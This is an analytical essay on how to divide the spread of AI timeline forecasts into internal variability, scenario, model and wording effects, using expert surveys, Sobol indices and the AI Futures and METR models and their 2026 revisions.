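With 8 doublings to go and σ = 0.5, a forecaster who expects two doublings a year gets a mean of 4 years and a variance of 0.25. One who expects one doubling a year gets a mean of 8 years and a variance of 2. The variance between the two means is 4 and the average variance within them is 1.125, so internal variability makes up 22% of the total. If σ is 1, its share rises to 53%. The split depends heavily on the size of the shocks, which is hard to estimate from a short record. Treating shocks as independent also makes the range too narrow, because a war or a collapse in funding can hold back progress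 for years.

The scatter of past invention dates provides a second proxy. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Such cases are a little like repeated runs of the same history, so the formula that Gruber and colleagues apply to climate runs can be used here too. It estimates the variance due to chance as half the average squared gap between the dates. For example, gaps of 1, 3 and 5 years would give a variance of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 2.4 years.

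This method probably underestimates internal variability. Once an invention becomes widely known, other people stop trying to make it, so long gaps seldom appear in such a list. Inventors working at the same time also live through the same wars and recessions, whose effects cancel when we subtract one date from the other. The gaps therefore measure only the luck of individual inventors, without the luck that affects the whole field. A careful forecaster would report internal variability as a range, with the estimate from invention dates near the bottom and that from a growth model with lasting shocks nearer the top.

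### Choices respond to forecasts and warnings

Hawkins and Sutton could treat emissions as independent of the climate models. But in AI, governments and investors react to the technology, sometimes within months. Suppose progress is either fast or slow, and a slowdown caused by regulation or a loss of funding adds six years. The table shows the number of years until a given AI system arrives.

| | No slowdown | Slowdown |
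|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 3 | 9 |
| Slow progress | 15 | 21 |

If all four cells are equally likely, scenario uncertainty is 3² = 9, model uncertainty is 6² = 36, and the total is 45. But suppose fast progress alarms governments, which then slow it down, while nobody bothers to restrain slow progress. Only the cells with 9 and 15 years can occur, and the total variance falls to 9. Now suppose that fast progress attracts so much money that nobody slows it, while slow progress drives investors away. The possible outcomes are then 3 and 21 years, and the variance is 81. With scenarios and models as S and M:

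Total = Var(S) + Var(M) + 2 Cov(S, M)

The covariance, which measures how much the two vary together, is zero in the first case, −18 in the second and +18 in the third. It differs from the interaction term of Yip and colleagues, which would be zero here because a slowdown adds six years whether progress is fast or slow. Covariance depends on how often each combination occurs, so running every model under every scenario can't reveal it. Experts have to estimate how likely each choice is if progress is fast and if it is slow.

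A related problem affects conditional questions. An expert asked about the risk of catastrophe if governments halt large training runs in 2028 may reason that only something alarming would have led to a halt, and give a higher number even though the halt itself makes AI safer. Karger and colleagues warn that the gap between their rapid and slow scenarios does not isolate what AI causes, since worlds with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too. Question writers can reduce this problem by stating why the halt happened, for instance that governments imposed it because of a dispute over energy. They can also ask about a rule instead of an event, such as a commitment to halt if a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

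Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a warning leads governments to act and no catastrophe follows, the original estimate may still have been correct given the choices people expected at the time. If forecasters state the choices they assume, others can check this later.

### Shared sources and untested forecasts

Climate models share code, and AI experts share evidence. Many of them read the same papers, follow the same benchmarks and know each other. If the errors of n experts have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

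n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 4.8, and no number of additional experts could raise it above 5. The shared part of the error does not show up in the spread.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in 2018. Attendees at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than those at the two general conferences. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who had thought less. More thought may have improved their judgment, or people who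 were already worried may have chosen to think about the risks more.

A survey can collect experts' answers before they see anyone else's and record which evidence each relied on, though this doesn't make the experts independent. Analysts can then group experts who rely on the same argument and give each group one vote, much as they might count several versions of one climate model as a single model. Asking experts what they would have said without a particular study shows how much of their agreement depends on it.

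Hawkins and Sutton gave more weight to models that had reproduced past warming. There is less basis for weighting AI forecasts this way. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, concluded that most earlier attempts had not been very effective, and the experts they consulted ranked validating forecasts among the top research priorities. One success they describe is a 1995 textbook that extrapolated the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a machine would reach the world champion's level in 1997. Chess had an agreed measure of ability with a long record, which general intelligence lacks.

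A forecast can be hard to score even when AI seems to have reached the milestone early. Researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem "without more input from humans", so whether AI has already done this depends on how much human help it had.

Forecasts can be partly tested before the outcome is known by looking at how they are revised. Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now, so their revisions should not keep going in the same direction. Researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If it keeps moving earlier in later surveys, that will show that researchers have been slow to respond to evidence, even if human-level AI has still not arrived.

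### How wording changes the answers

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. To keep the survey short and test the effect of wording, they gave randomly chosen groups different questions. Each person who forecast a date gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

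This survey produced the forecasts of 2047 and 2116 for two similar milestones. The 2047 forecast, based on 1,714 answers, is for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2116 forecast, based on 774 answers, is for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The second forecast is 69 years later than the first, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had found gaps of 77 and 104 years.

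The organizers do not know the reason. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that machines would take over last. This may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have forecast when employers would replace workers, although both questions were only about feasibility.

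A smaller change in format also had a large effect. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave years, such as the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%. The other half received fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and gave probabilities. Answers in the first format put the 50% point 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the organizers combined the two sets of answers with equal weight.

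Pooling such answers creates variance that looks like disagreement. If two equal groups have means D years apart, that gap adds D²/4 to the pooled variance. The 17-year gap between the formats would add about 72, equivalent to a standard deviation of 8.5 years. The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations would add about 1,190, or 34.5 years. These are only approximations, because the survey's figures are the years by which forecasts reach 50% probability, not means, but they show how much spread can arise without any difference in belief.

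Estimates of the probability of catastrophe also vary with the wording of the question. One group gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group gave a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second group's estimates should have been lower, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

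Newer surveys have not solved this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert in its LEAP survey saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of panelists would later choose "rapid" as best describing the world. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, too few for it to win, would have given the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and thought that otherwise no one would. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report.

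Karger and colleagues asked instead for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists gave an average of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked when AI will reach a more measurable milestone, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. A shared benchmark removes some ambiguity, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by human-level AI.

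### Measuring the noise

To measure how careless or unstable individual answers are, a survey can ask the same people the same question twice. Let y be an answer, b the person's belief, f the effect of the wording and e everything that varies from one occasion to the next:

y = b + f + e

If belief and wording stay the same, the variance of e is half the average squared difference between the two answers, as it is for repeated climate runs. If forecasts on a panel have a variance of 100, and the average squared difference between each person's first and second answers is 60, the noise variance is 30, which leaves 70 for real disagreement. Averaging each person's two answers would cut the noise variance to 15.

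Repeating a survey after a day can make the noise look too small, because people may remember what they wrote, while repeating it after a year makes the noise look too large, because they have learned new things. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the mean among people who answered both times rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Individual answers moved more, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

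The average squared change was therefore at least 0.26. If nobody's beliefs had changed, the noise variance would be at least 0.13, a standard deviation of about a third of a level. Some beliefs surely did change, given how much AI improved in those months. But the 11% who moved sharply down while the averages rose are a reason to suspect noise. A second repetition after two weeks would help distinguish noise from real changes in belief.

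If someone misunderstands a question the same way both times, repeating it exactly cannot reveal the misunderstanding, so a survey has to reword the question. Giving each wording to a different random group, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, measures the average effect of the rewording. If the same people instead answer both wordings, in random order and some time apart, the results also show whether the rewording affects some people more than others.

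None of this shows which answers are closer to the truth. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, use the outcomes of past forecasts to find out. Their model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity Z\* is above zero, and that forecaster i bases a probability on an imperfect reading of it, Zᵢ. With the variance of Z\* set to 1:

Bias = E[Zᵢ] − E[Z\*]

Information = Cov(Zᵢ, Z\*)

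Noise = Var(Zᵢ) − Cov(Zᵢ, Z\*)

Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in a forecaster's readings that follows what happens, and noise is the rest. If the readings have a variance of 0.5 and a covariance with Z\* of 0.3, information is 0.3 and noise is 0.2. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies. Training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters each improved accuracy, partly by reducing noise.

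For AI, this model can use only questions that have already resolved, such as those about benchmark scores. An analyst could estimate each group's noise on these questions and assume that the noise is at least as large for distant events, where forecasters get no feedback. That assumption is plausible but untested. Bias on resolved questions is a weaker guide to bias on distant ones, because people who underestimated progress on benchmarks may still overestimate how soon that progress will transform the economy.

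### What to clean before dividing anything

The first step is to fix plain mistakes. Some respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues entered a year such as 2033 when asked for a number of years, so the organizers subtracted 2023. Another 196 gave probabilities that fell over time. An event cannot be less likely to have happened by a later date, so the organizers removed those answers. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, has published the anonymized responses, so others can test different rules for handling such mistakes.

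Answers of "never" need special care because a single one can dominate a calculation of variance. Grace and colleagues entered them as 100 million years, which made no difference to their results because they averaged probability curves. If variance were calculated instead, one such answer among 1,000 would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 3 million years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated anything above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the numerical analysis, which affected 15 of their 164 complete responses. Even with that cutoff, a single answer of 5,000 years among 1,000 would produce a standard deviation of 158 years. After those exclusions, their mean forecast for AI that can do 90% of human tasks was still 65 years, against a median of 25.

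Leaving out "never" answers also removes the most skeptical people and makes the group look more united than it is. It is better to ask separately, as LEAP does, whether the event will happen by some date and, if it does, when. The spread in answers to each question can then be divided on its own. Another option is to ask for the probability that the event will happen by a fixed year, such as 2040, and divide the spread in those probabilities. Because a probability must be between 0% and 100%, a person who expects a very distant date can widen the spread only so much. Analysts who need dates can use the logarithm of the number of years, where going from 5 years to 10 counts as much as going from 50 to 100.

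The next step is to check for answers that contradict each other. A person's unconditional forecast should lie between their lowest and highest forecasts for the individual scenarios. Karger and colleagues checked this and other conditions, and let participants revise the answers that failed. This is better than deleting the answers immediately, because the person may have a good reason for them or may have mistyped. Where a clear contradiction remained, they excluded the forecasts for that outcome, and their overall results changed little. LEAP's survey on major risks allows a similar check, since the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a catastrophe from any source as well as from AI, and the chance from AI cannot be larger than the chance from any source.

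An analyst should deal with wording only after that. Forecasts of different milestones should be analyzed separately unless the same people answered both questions. If random groups received different question formats, the analyst can compare people within each format or add format as another source of variance alongside scenarios and models. The analyst should subtract the noise estimated from repeated answers last, because typing errors and misread questions would otherwise inflate that estimate.

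Unusual answers should stay in the data if they are coherent and the person confirms them. Someone who expects AGI next year, or not for two centuries, may have understood the question, and removing such people would reduce the disagreement the calculation is meant to explain. Analysts should therefore write down their cleaning rules before they see the answers, and report how the shares change under stricter and looser rules.

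## Dividing the spread of timeline forecasts

Some timelines come from models, sets of equations that turn assumptions about spending, chips and research into an arrival date. Anyone can rerun such a model with one assumption changed, so an analyst can compare every model under every scenario, as Hawkins and Sutton did for warming. The same arithmetic works for a survey in which each expert gives a date for each scenario.

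### From dates to shares of the variance

The analyst first picks one milestone that several models can forecast, such as the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The next choice is the unit, which is usually the logarithm of the number of years from now or, if some answers are "never", the probability of arrival by a fixed date. With base-2 logarithms, 1 means two years, 2 means four, and each extra point doubles the wait.

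The analyst then lists the models and the scenarios. Models should differ in how they explain AI progress. Two that share the same equations and differ only in a constant count as one model with an uncertain input. Scenarios should differ only in what people choose to do. The analyst runs every model under every scenario many times, with new random draws each time, and then divides the variance of all the results.

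Suppose three models forecast a milestone with and without a deliberate slowdown, and all six combinations are equally likely. The table shows the average result on the log scale, with the number of years in brackets.

| | No slowdown | Slowdown | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 (2 years) | 2 (4 years) | 1.5 |
| Model B | 2 (4 years) | 3 (8 years) | 2.5 |
| Model C | 4 (16 years) | 6 (64 years) | 5.0 |
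| Mean | 2.33 | 3.67 | 3.0 |

Within each cell, luck adds a variance of 0.25. This is a standard deviation of 0.5, enough to multiply or divide the wait by 1.4. The formulas of Yip and colleagues then give:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | (1.5² + 0.5² + 2²) / 3 | 2.167 | 74% |
| Scenario | 0.667² | 0.444 | 15% |
| Interaction | (0.167² + 0.167² + 0.333²) / 3 | 0.056 | 2% |
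| Internal variability | 0.25 | 0.250 | 9% |
| Total | | 2.917 | 100% |

The interaction arises because a slowdown doubles the wait in models A and B but quadruples it in model C. The Hawkins–Sutton formula again includes this interaction in model uncertainty. The variance across models is 1.556 without a slowdown and 2.889 with one. The average of the two, 2.222, raises the model share to 76%.

As with climate projections, the range would narrow by less than these shares suggest. The total standard deviation is 1.71, so the range within one standard deviation of the central estimate of 8 years runs from about 2.4 to 26 years. Learning which model is right would remove 74% of the variance on average and leave a standard deviation of 0.87. The range would still run from about half the central estimate to nearly twice it.

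The size of the interaction depends on the unit. When the spread across the same six cells is measured in years, leaving luck aside, models account for 59%, scenarios for 17% and interaction for 24%. A slowdown that doubles every wait adds two years to a two-year wait and four years to a four-year wait, so models A and B show an interaction in years but none on the log scale. Anyone who reports a large interaction should therefore state the unit.

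The variance can also be divided for whether the milestone arrives within eight years, counted as 1 if it does and 0 if not. If luck follows a bell curve on the log scale, the probability of arrival by then is almost 100% in model A without a slowdown, 50% in model B with a slowdown, and close to zero in model C with or without one. About 70% of the variance then comes from models, 3% from scenarios, 5% from interaction and 22% from luck. Scenarios matter less here because a slowdown seldom moves the milestone across the eight-year line. This division is more relevant to a decision with a deadline than the division of dates.

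### Sobol indices

Timeline models often have dozens of uncertain inputs, too many for a table of every combination. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, extend the same division to any number of inputs. The first-order index, as Sustainable Solutions Lab's *Sensitivity Analysis* defines it, is the fraction of the variance in a model's output that comes from one input acting alone. The total index adds every interaction in which that input takes part. If Y is the arrival time on the log scale and X is one of several independent inputs:

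First-order index of X = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Total index of X = E[Var(Y | every input except X)] / Var(Y)

The first formula is the between term in the law of total variance, divided by the total variance. It gives the share of the variance that a person expects to lose by learning only X. The second gives the share that would remain after learning everything except X. In the example, the choice of model has a first-order index of 74% and a total index of 76%, while the choice of scenario has 15% and 17%. The Hawkins–Sutton model share is therefore a total index. First-order indices can sum to less than 100% because they leave out interactions, and total indices can sum to more because they count each interaction once for every input involved.

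The first-order index is the better guide for choosing which single question to study. The total index is useful for simplifying a model, since an input with a total index near zero can take any plausible value without changing the spread.

Simulation can estimate both indices without a formula for the model. For the first-order index, the model is run in pairs that share the same value of X but have newly drawn values of every other input. The index is the covariance between the paired results divided by the total variance. For the total index, only X is redrawn within each pair, and the index is half the average squared difference between the paired results, divided by the total variance. Gruber and colleagues used this calculation for repeated climate runs, and here it is applied to any input.

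### Who belongs in the ensemble

Removing model C from the example changes each source's share of the variance. Models A and B differ by one point, a slowdown adds one point to each, and luck is unchanged, so each of the three sources has a variance of 0.25. The total falls from 2.917 to 0.75, and each source accounts for one third of it. A research program on rival models, which had looked five times as valuable as one on policy, now looks no better, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

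Giving model C less weight is a compromise, but an unusual model keeps a large influence even at a low weight. If A and B each get 45% and C gets 10%, models still account for 64% of the variance, scenarios for 19% and luck for 16%. A report of the shares should therefore list the models and their weights, and give the result of leaving out each model in turn.

Real forecasts show the same effect. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

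| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

With time measured on a log scale from the month of publication, disagreement among the three forecasters makes up about 8% to 14% of the variance, depending on how one treats the long right tails. The rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement's share is far below the 51% that Murphy and colleagues found across the questions in the LEAP survey, which is unsurprising because the three work together and use the same model. Adding a hypothetical forecaster with a median of January 2050 and average uncertainty would raise that share to nearly 40%.

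### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the model the three share. The model's main measure of ability is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a company get the same result with half the computing power, its effective compute doubles without new chips.

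In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The original version of the model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can reliably complete. It extended the trend to a level chosen to represent an Automated Coder and calculated the effective compute needed to get there. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% at that level.

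Faster coding speeds up AI research, but only up to a point, because companies also need computing power to run experiments. The second stage tracks research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from them. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes all human researchers at the company obsolete. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarized the central loop in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025):

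Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Growth of S = S^(1−β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, and β sets how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste. Better coding and taste then increase research effort. If each doubling of effective compute produces more than β doublings of taste, successive improvements come faster even without more chips. With Lifland's settings, this happened in 38% of simulations.

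The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The inputs that matter most include both kinds:

| Input | Main basis | What it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | METR's measurements | Date of the Automated Coder |
| Whether each doubling is easier than the last | Theory and judgment | Date of the Automated Coder |
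| Time horizon that counts as an Automated Coder | Judgment | Date of the Automated Coder |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Past speed at which AI passed through the human range on other measures | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |
| Speed of research with unlimited coding labor | Thought experiments about human researchers | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |

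For the last of these, the 90% range ran from a factor of 2 to a factor of 201.

### Which inputs drive the date

The second input in the table has an extreme effect. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Kwa wrote, changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The reason is a property of repeated doublings. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

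D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months, or simply nD if r is 1. When r is below 1, even an infinite number of doublings takes only D / (1 − r) months. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, the median the forecasters used in December 2025, and r = 0.9, the time horizon would become infinite in under five years. The full model applies r to effective compute and not to calendar time, but the effect is similar.

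The value of r also changes how much the third input matters. The developers have used required time horizons from one year to about 125 years, a gap of seven doublings. If the lower requirement is 14 doublings away, the simplified formula gives these waits in years:

| | 14 doublings needed | 21 doublings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time (r = 0.9) | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Every doubling takes equally long (r = 1) | 6.4 | 9.6 |

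The stricter requirement adds about half a year to the forecast if doublings get faster and more than three years if they do not. A study of what an Automated Coder needs would therefore be of little use to someone convinced that doublings will get much faster (r well below 1). Varying one input at a time around a single set of values can miss this interaction, but a total sensitivity index would detect it.

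In notes on the developers' own sensitivity analysis, Kwa also lists these inputs, along with the current doubling time, as the ones that most affect the date of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo reported a similar test in December 2025. Assuming a constant doubling time delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Adding the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models moved the date up to 2030.

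Computing a full set of Sobol indices for this model would not take long. Estimating first-order and total indices for k inputs from N samples takes N(k + 2) runs, so the 33 parameters that METR counts would need 35,000 runs for 1,000 samples. At about a second per run on the developers' server, that is about ten hours. Correlation between some of the model's inputs is a harder problem. For example, in runs where coding ability improves quickly, research taste tends to improve quickly too. Correlated inputs share part of the variance, and the formulas above no longer cleanly separate their contributions. The analyst can treat the correlated inputs as one group and calculate a single index for it.

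A grouped index would also help separate the variance due to guessed inputs from the variance due to measured ones. If the guesses account for most of it, new experiments designed to replace them will narrow the forecast more than another year of benchmark results.

### Errors that simulation does not show

Simulation varies a model's inputs but keeps its equations. An earlier model, published in April 2025 with the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, shows how much this can leave out. The blogger titotal objected, among other things, that the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then used their own judgment instead of the curve to forecast when AI would reach the top score.

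The authors replied that adjusting a statistical fit by judgment is legitimate, and that despite its flaws their model was still the "least bad" one available. The first point is reasonable, since a curve fitted to a few scores deserves no special trust, but it means the resulting spread reflects the authors' judgment more than the equations suggest. The second point does not help divide the variance, because the least bad model can still be wrong by years. When the new version came out, titotal asked for some attempt to validate it against real data, and noted that METR's plain exponential trend had held up for almost a year while the faster growth predicted in 2025 had not appeared.

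By then the developers had found serious problems themselves. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, if time horizons grew faster than exponentially. It gave September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year gap as follows:

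| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for various inputs | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

The first row combines two corrections. The old model omitted diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the pace of progress forever. It also overestimated the contribution of AI systems part of the way to full automation, partly because of a bug. Slower measured progress in time horizons accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years, and the developers say the modeling changes moved their views more than new evidence did.

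The old model left out diminishing returns, so none of its thousands of runs could show what difference they would make. The new model gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. A Sobol analysis would have ranked the old model's inputs correctly but missed this omission, one of the largest sources of error. Mistakes of this kind are reducible ignorance, and they are easy to reduce because someone can find them by reading the equations, without waiting for new data.

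Forecasters can allow for undiscovered mistakes by widening or shifting the model's output. Lifland moved the December 2025 median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. This adjustment is a guess. It belongs under model uncertainty when the variance is divided, but an analyst who uses only the simulations will miss it.

### Models built in other ways

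Comparing models with different structures is the best available check on structural error. The oldest approach is to estimate how much computing power would match the human brain and when computers will have it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a brain, allowed for improving algorithms, and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

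Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model starts from a similar training requirement and adds the effect of AI on research. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Davidson's original settings put AGI in 2040. The interactive version described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes 10,000 samples of the inputs. It also offers a second set with more aggressive assumptions about the computing power required, and what Epoch AI calls a superficial analysis of which inputs matter.

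GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, uses the same method to estimate the training requirement but also tracks how AI affects the wider economy and how the resulting growth feeds back into AI progress. Neither the AI Futures Model nor METR's simpler model includes this feedback. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give an AGI date of 2034.

New data has had a larger effect on the Full Takeoff Model than on the AI Futures Model in 2025. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating the inputs without changing the equations moves the median from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Whether data or model design matters more varies from model to model, so a single sensitivity analysis cannot settle the question for the field.

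METR's simpler model tests how many of the details are necessary. It has 8 parameters, leaves out both time horizons and research taste, and follows the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their labor on each one grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). That factor is 2 when AI can do half the tasks and 100 when it can do 99%. If L is human labor, C is computing power, and α and ζ set the returns to each:

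Growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as C × S grows. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, close to the AI Futures Model's forecast at the time.

METR also ran a sensitivity analysis, fixing one parameter at a time, drawing the others at random and plotting the median date. This is close to a first-order index, which would use the variance of the mean date instead. The two parameters with large effects were β and how much effective compute must grow for AI to take over more tasks. Even at the slow end, with a 37-fold increase needed to go from 50% to 73% of tasks, the median date was only 2036. A high β of 0.9 gave 2034, so according to METR it would take unfavorable values of both to push the date past 2036. The relative weight of labor and computing power had little effect because both were growing fast.

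The spread from this model is only part of the uncertainty. Human labor and computing power follow fixed paths in every run, with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Investment and export controls could change those paths, but the runs leave out this scenario uncertainty. They also leave out internal variability, since the equations have no random shocks. All of the variance comes from the parameters of a single model structure. METR could not test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

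The agreement between these models is also weaker evidence than it looks. METR's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model and takes several inputs from it, and GATE and the Full Takeoff Model use the same method to estimate the computing power that AGI requires.

### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. These are the medians for the Automated Coder:

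| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, new and better measurements from METR led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one after a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him, though both figures are guesses. On a plain exponential trend with a doubling time of four months, lowering the requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

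In August the group addressed the weakest part of the model. Nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and people strongly disagreed about whether doublings would get faster. Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those companies' programmers. The model combined the three methods using each forecaster's weights. The methods produced similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident.

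A simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. If u is the uplift today and the excess over 1 doubles every D months, the time until uplift reaches 20, Kokotajlo's estimate for an Automated Coder, is

D × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2 and a doubling time of D = 5 months. The excess, u − 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. The top of the range in a METR study was u = 1.2, though METR thought the study underestimated the effect. Starting from 1.2 with the same doubling time would give 33 months. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggest, after a correction, a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would give 15 months if u starts at 2.

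If both values of u and both values of D are equally likely, today's uplift accounts for about 60% of the variance on the log scale and its doubling time for about 40%. The two inputs don't interact, because the formula multiplies a part that depends on D by a part that depends on u, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. These shares depend on the values chosen, but companies could measure both inputs within months.

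In November, METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic surprised the model. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their August simulations had given a probability of less than 4% to an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. To update the forecast, they kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate and compared the result with several simpler methods. All of the dates are for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder:

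| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift relative to a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

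Filtering simulations in this way is a standard method of learning from evidence, but it works best when the model gave the evidence a reasonable probability beforehand. Here the surviving runs come from the edge of the distribution, where several inputs had extreme values. A result that unlikely is also a reason to doubt the equations. The group looked for errors in both the inputs and the structure but reached no firm conclusion. When the group also required the runs to match an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later. The five methods also share evidence, since most depend on data from Anthropic.

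The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks depends on AI first automating AI research and then quickly surpassing experts in every other field. The economics blogger Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the new evidence, METR's measurement of how fast AI research is going, concerns only the first step. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate this research but doubt the second step, because collecting data in other fields could take years. In the AI Futures Model, the second step follows from more of the same kind of progress. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. If the evidence does concern only the first step, METR's estimate reduces the uncertainty about when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive but leaves most of the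 disagreement about superintelligence in place.

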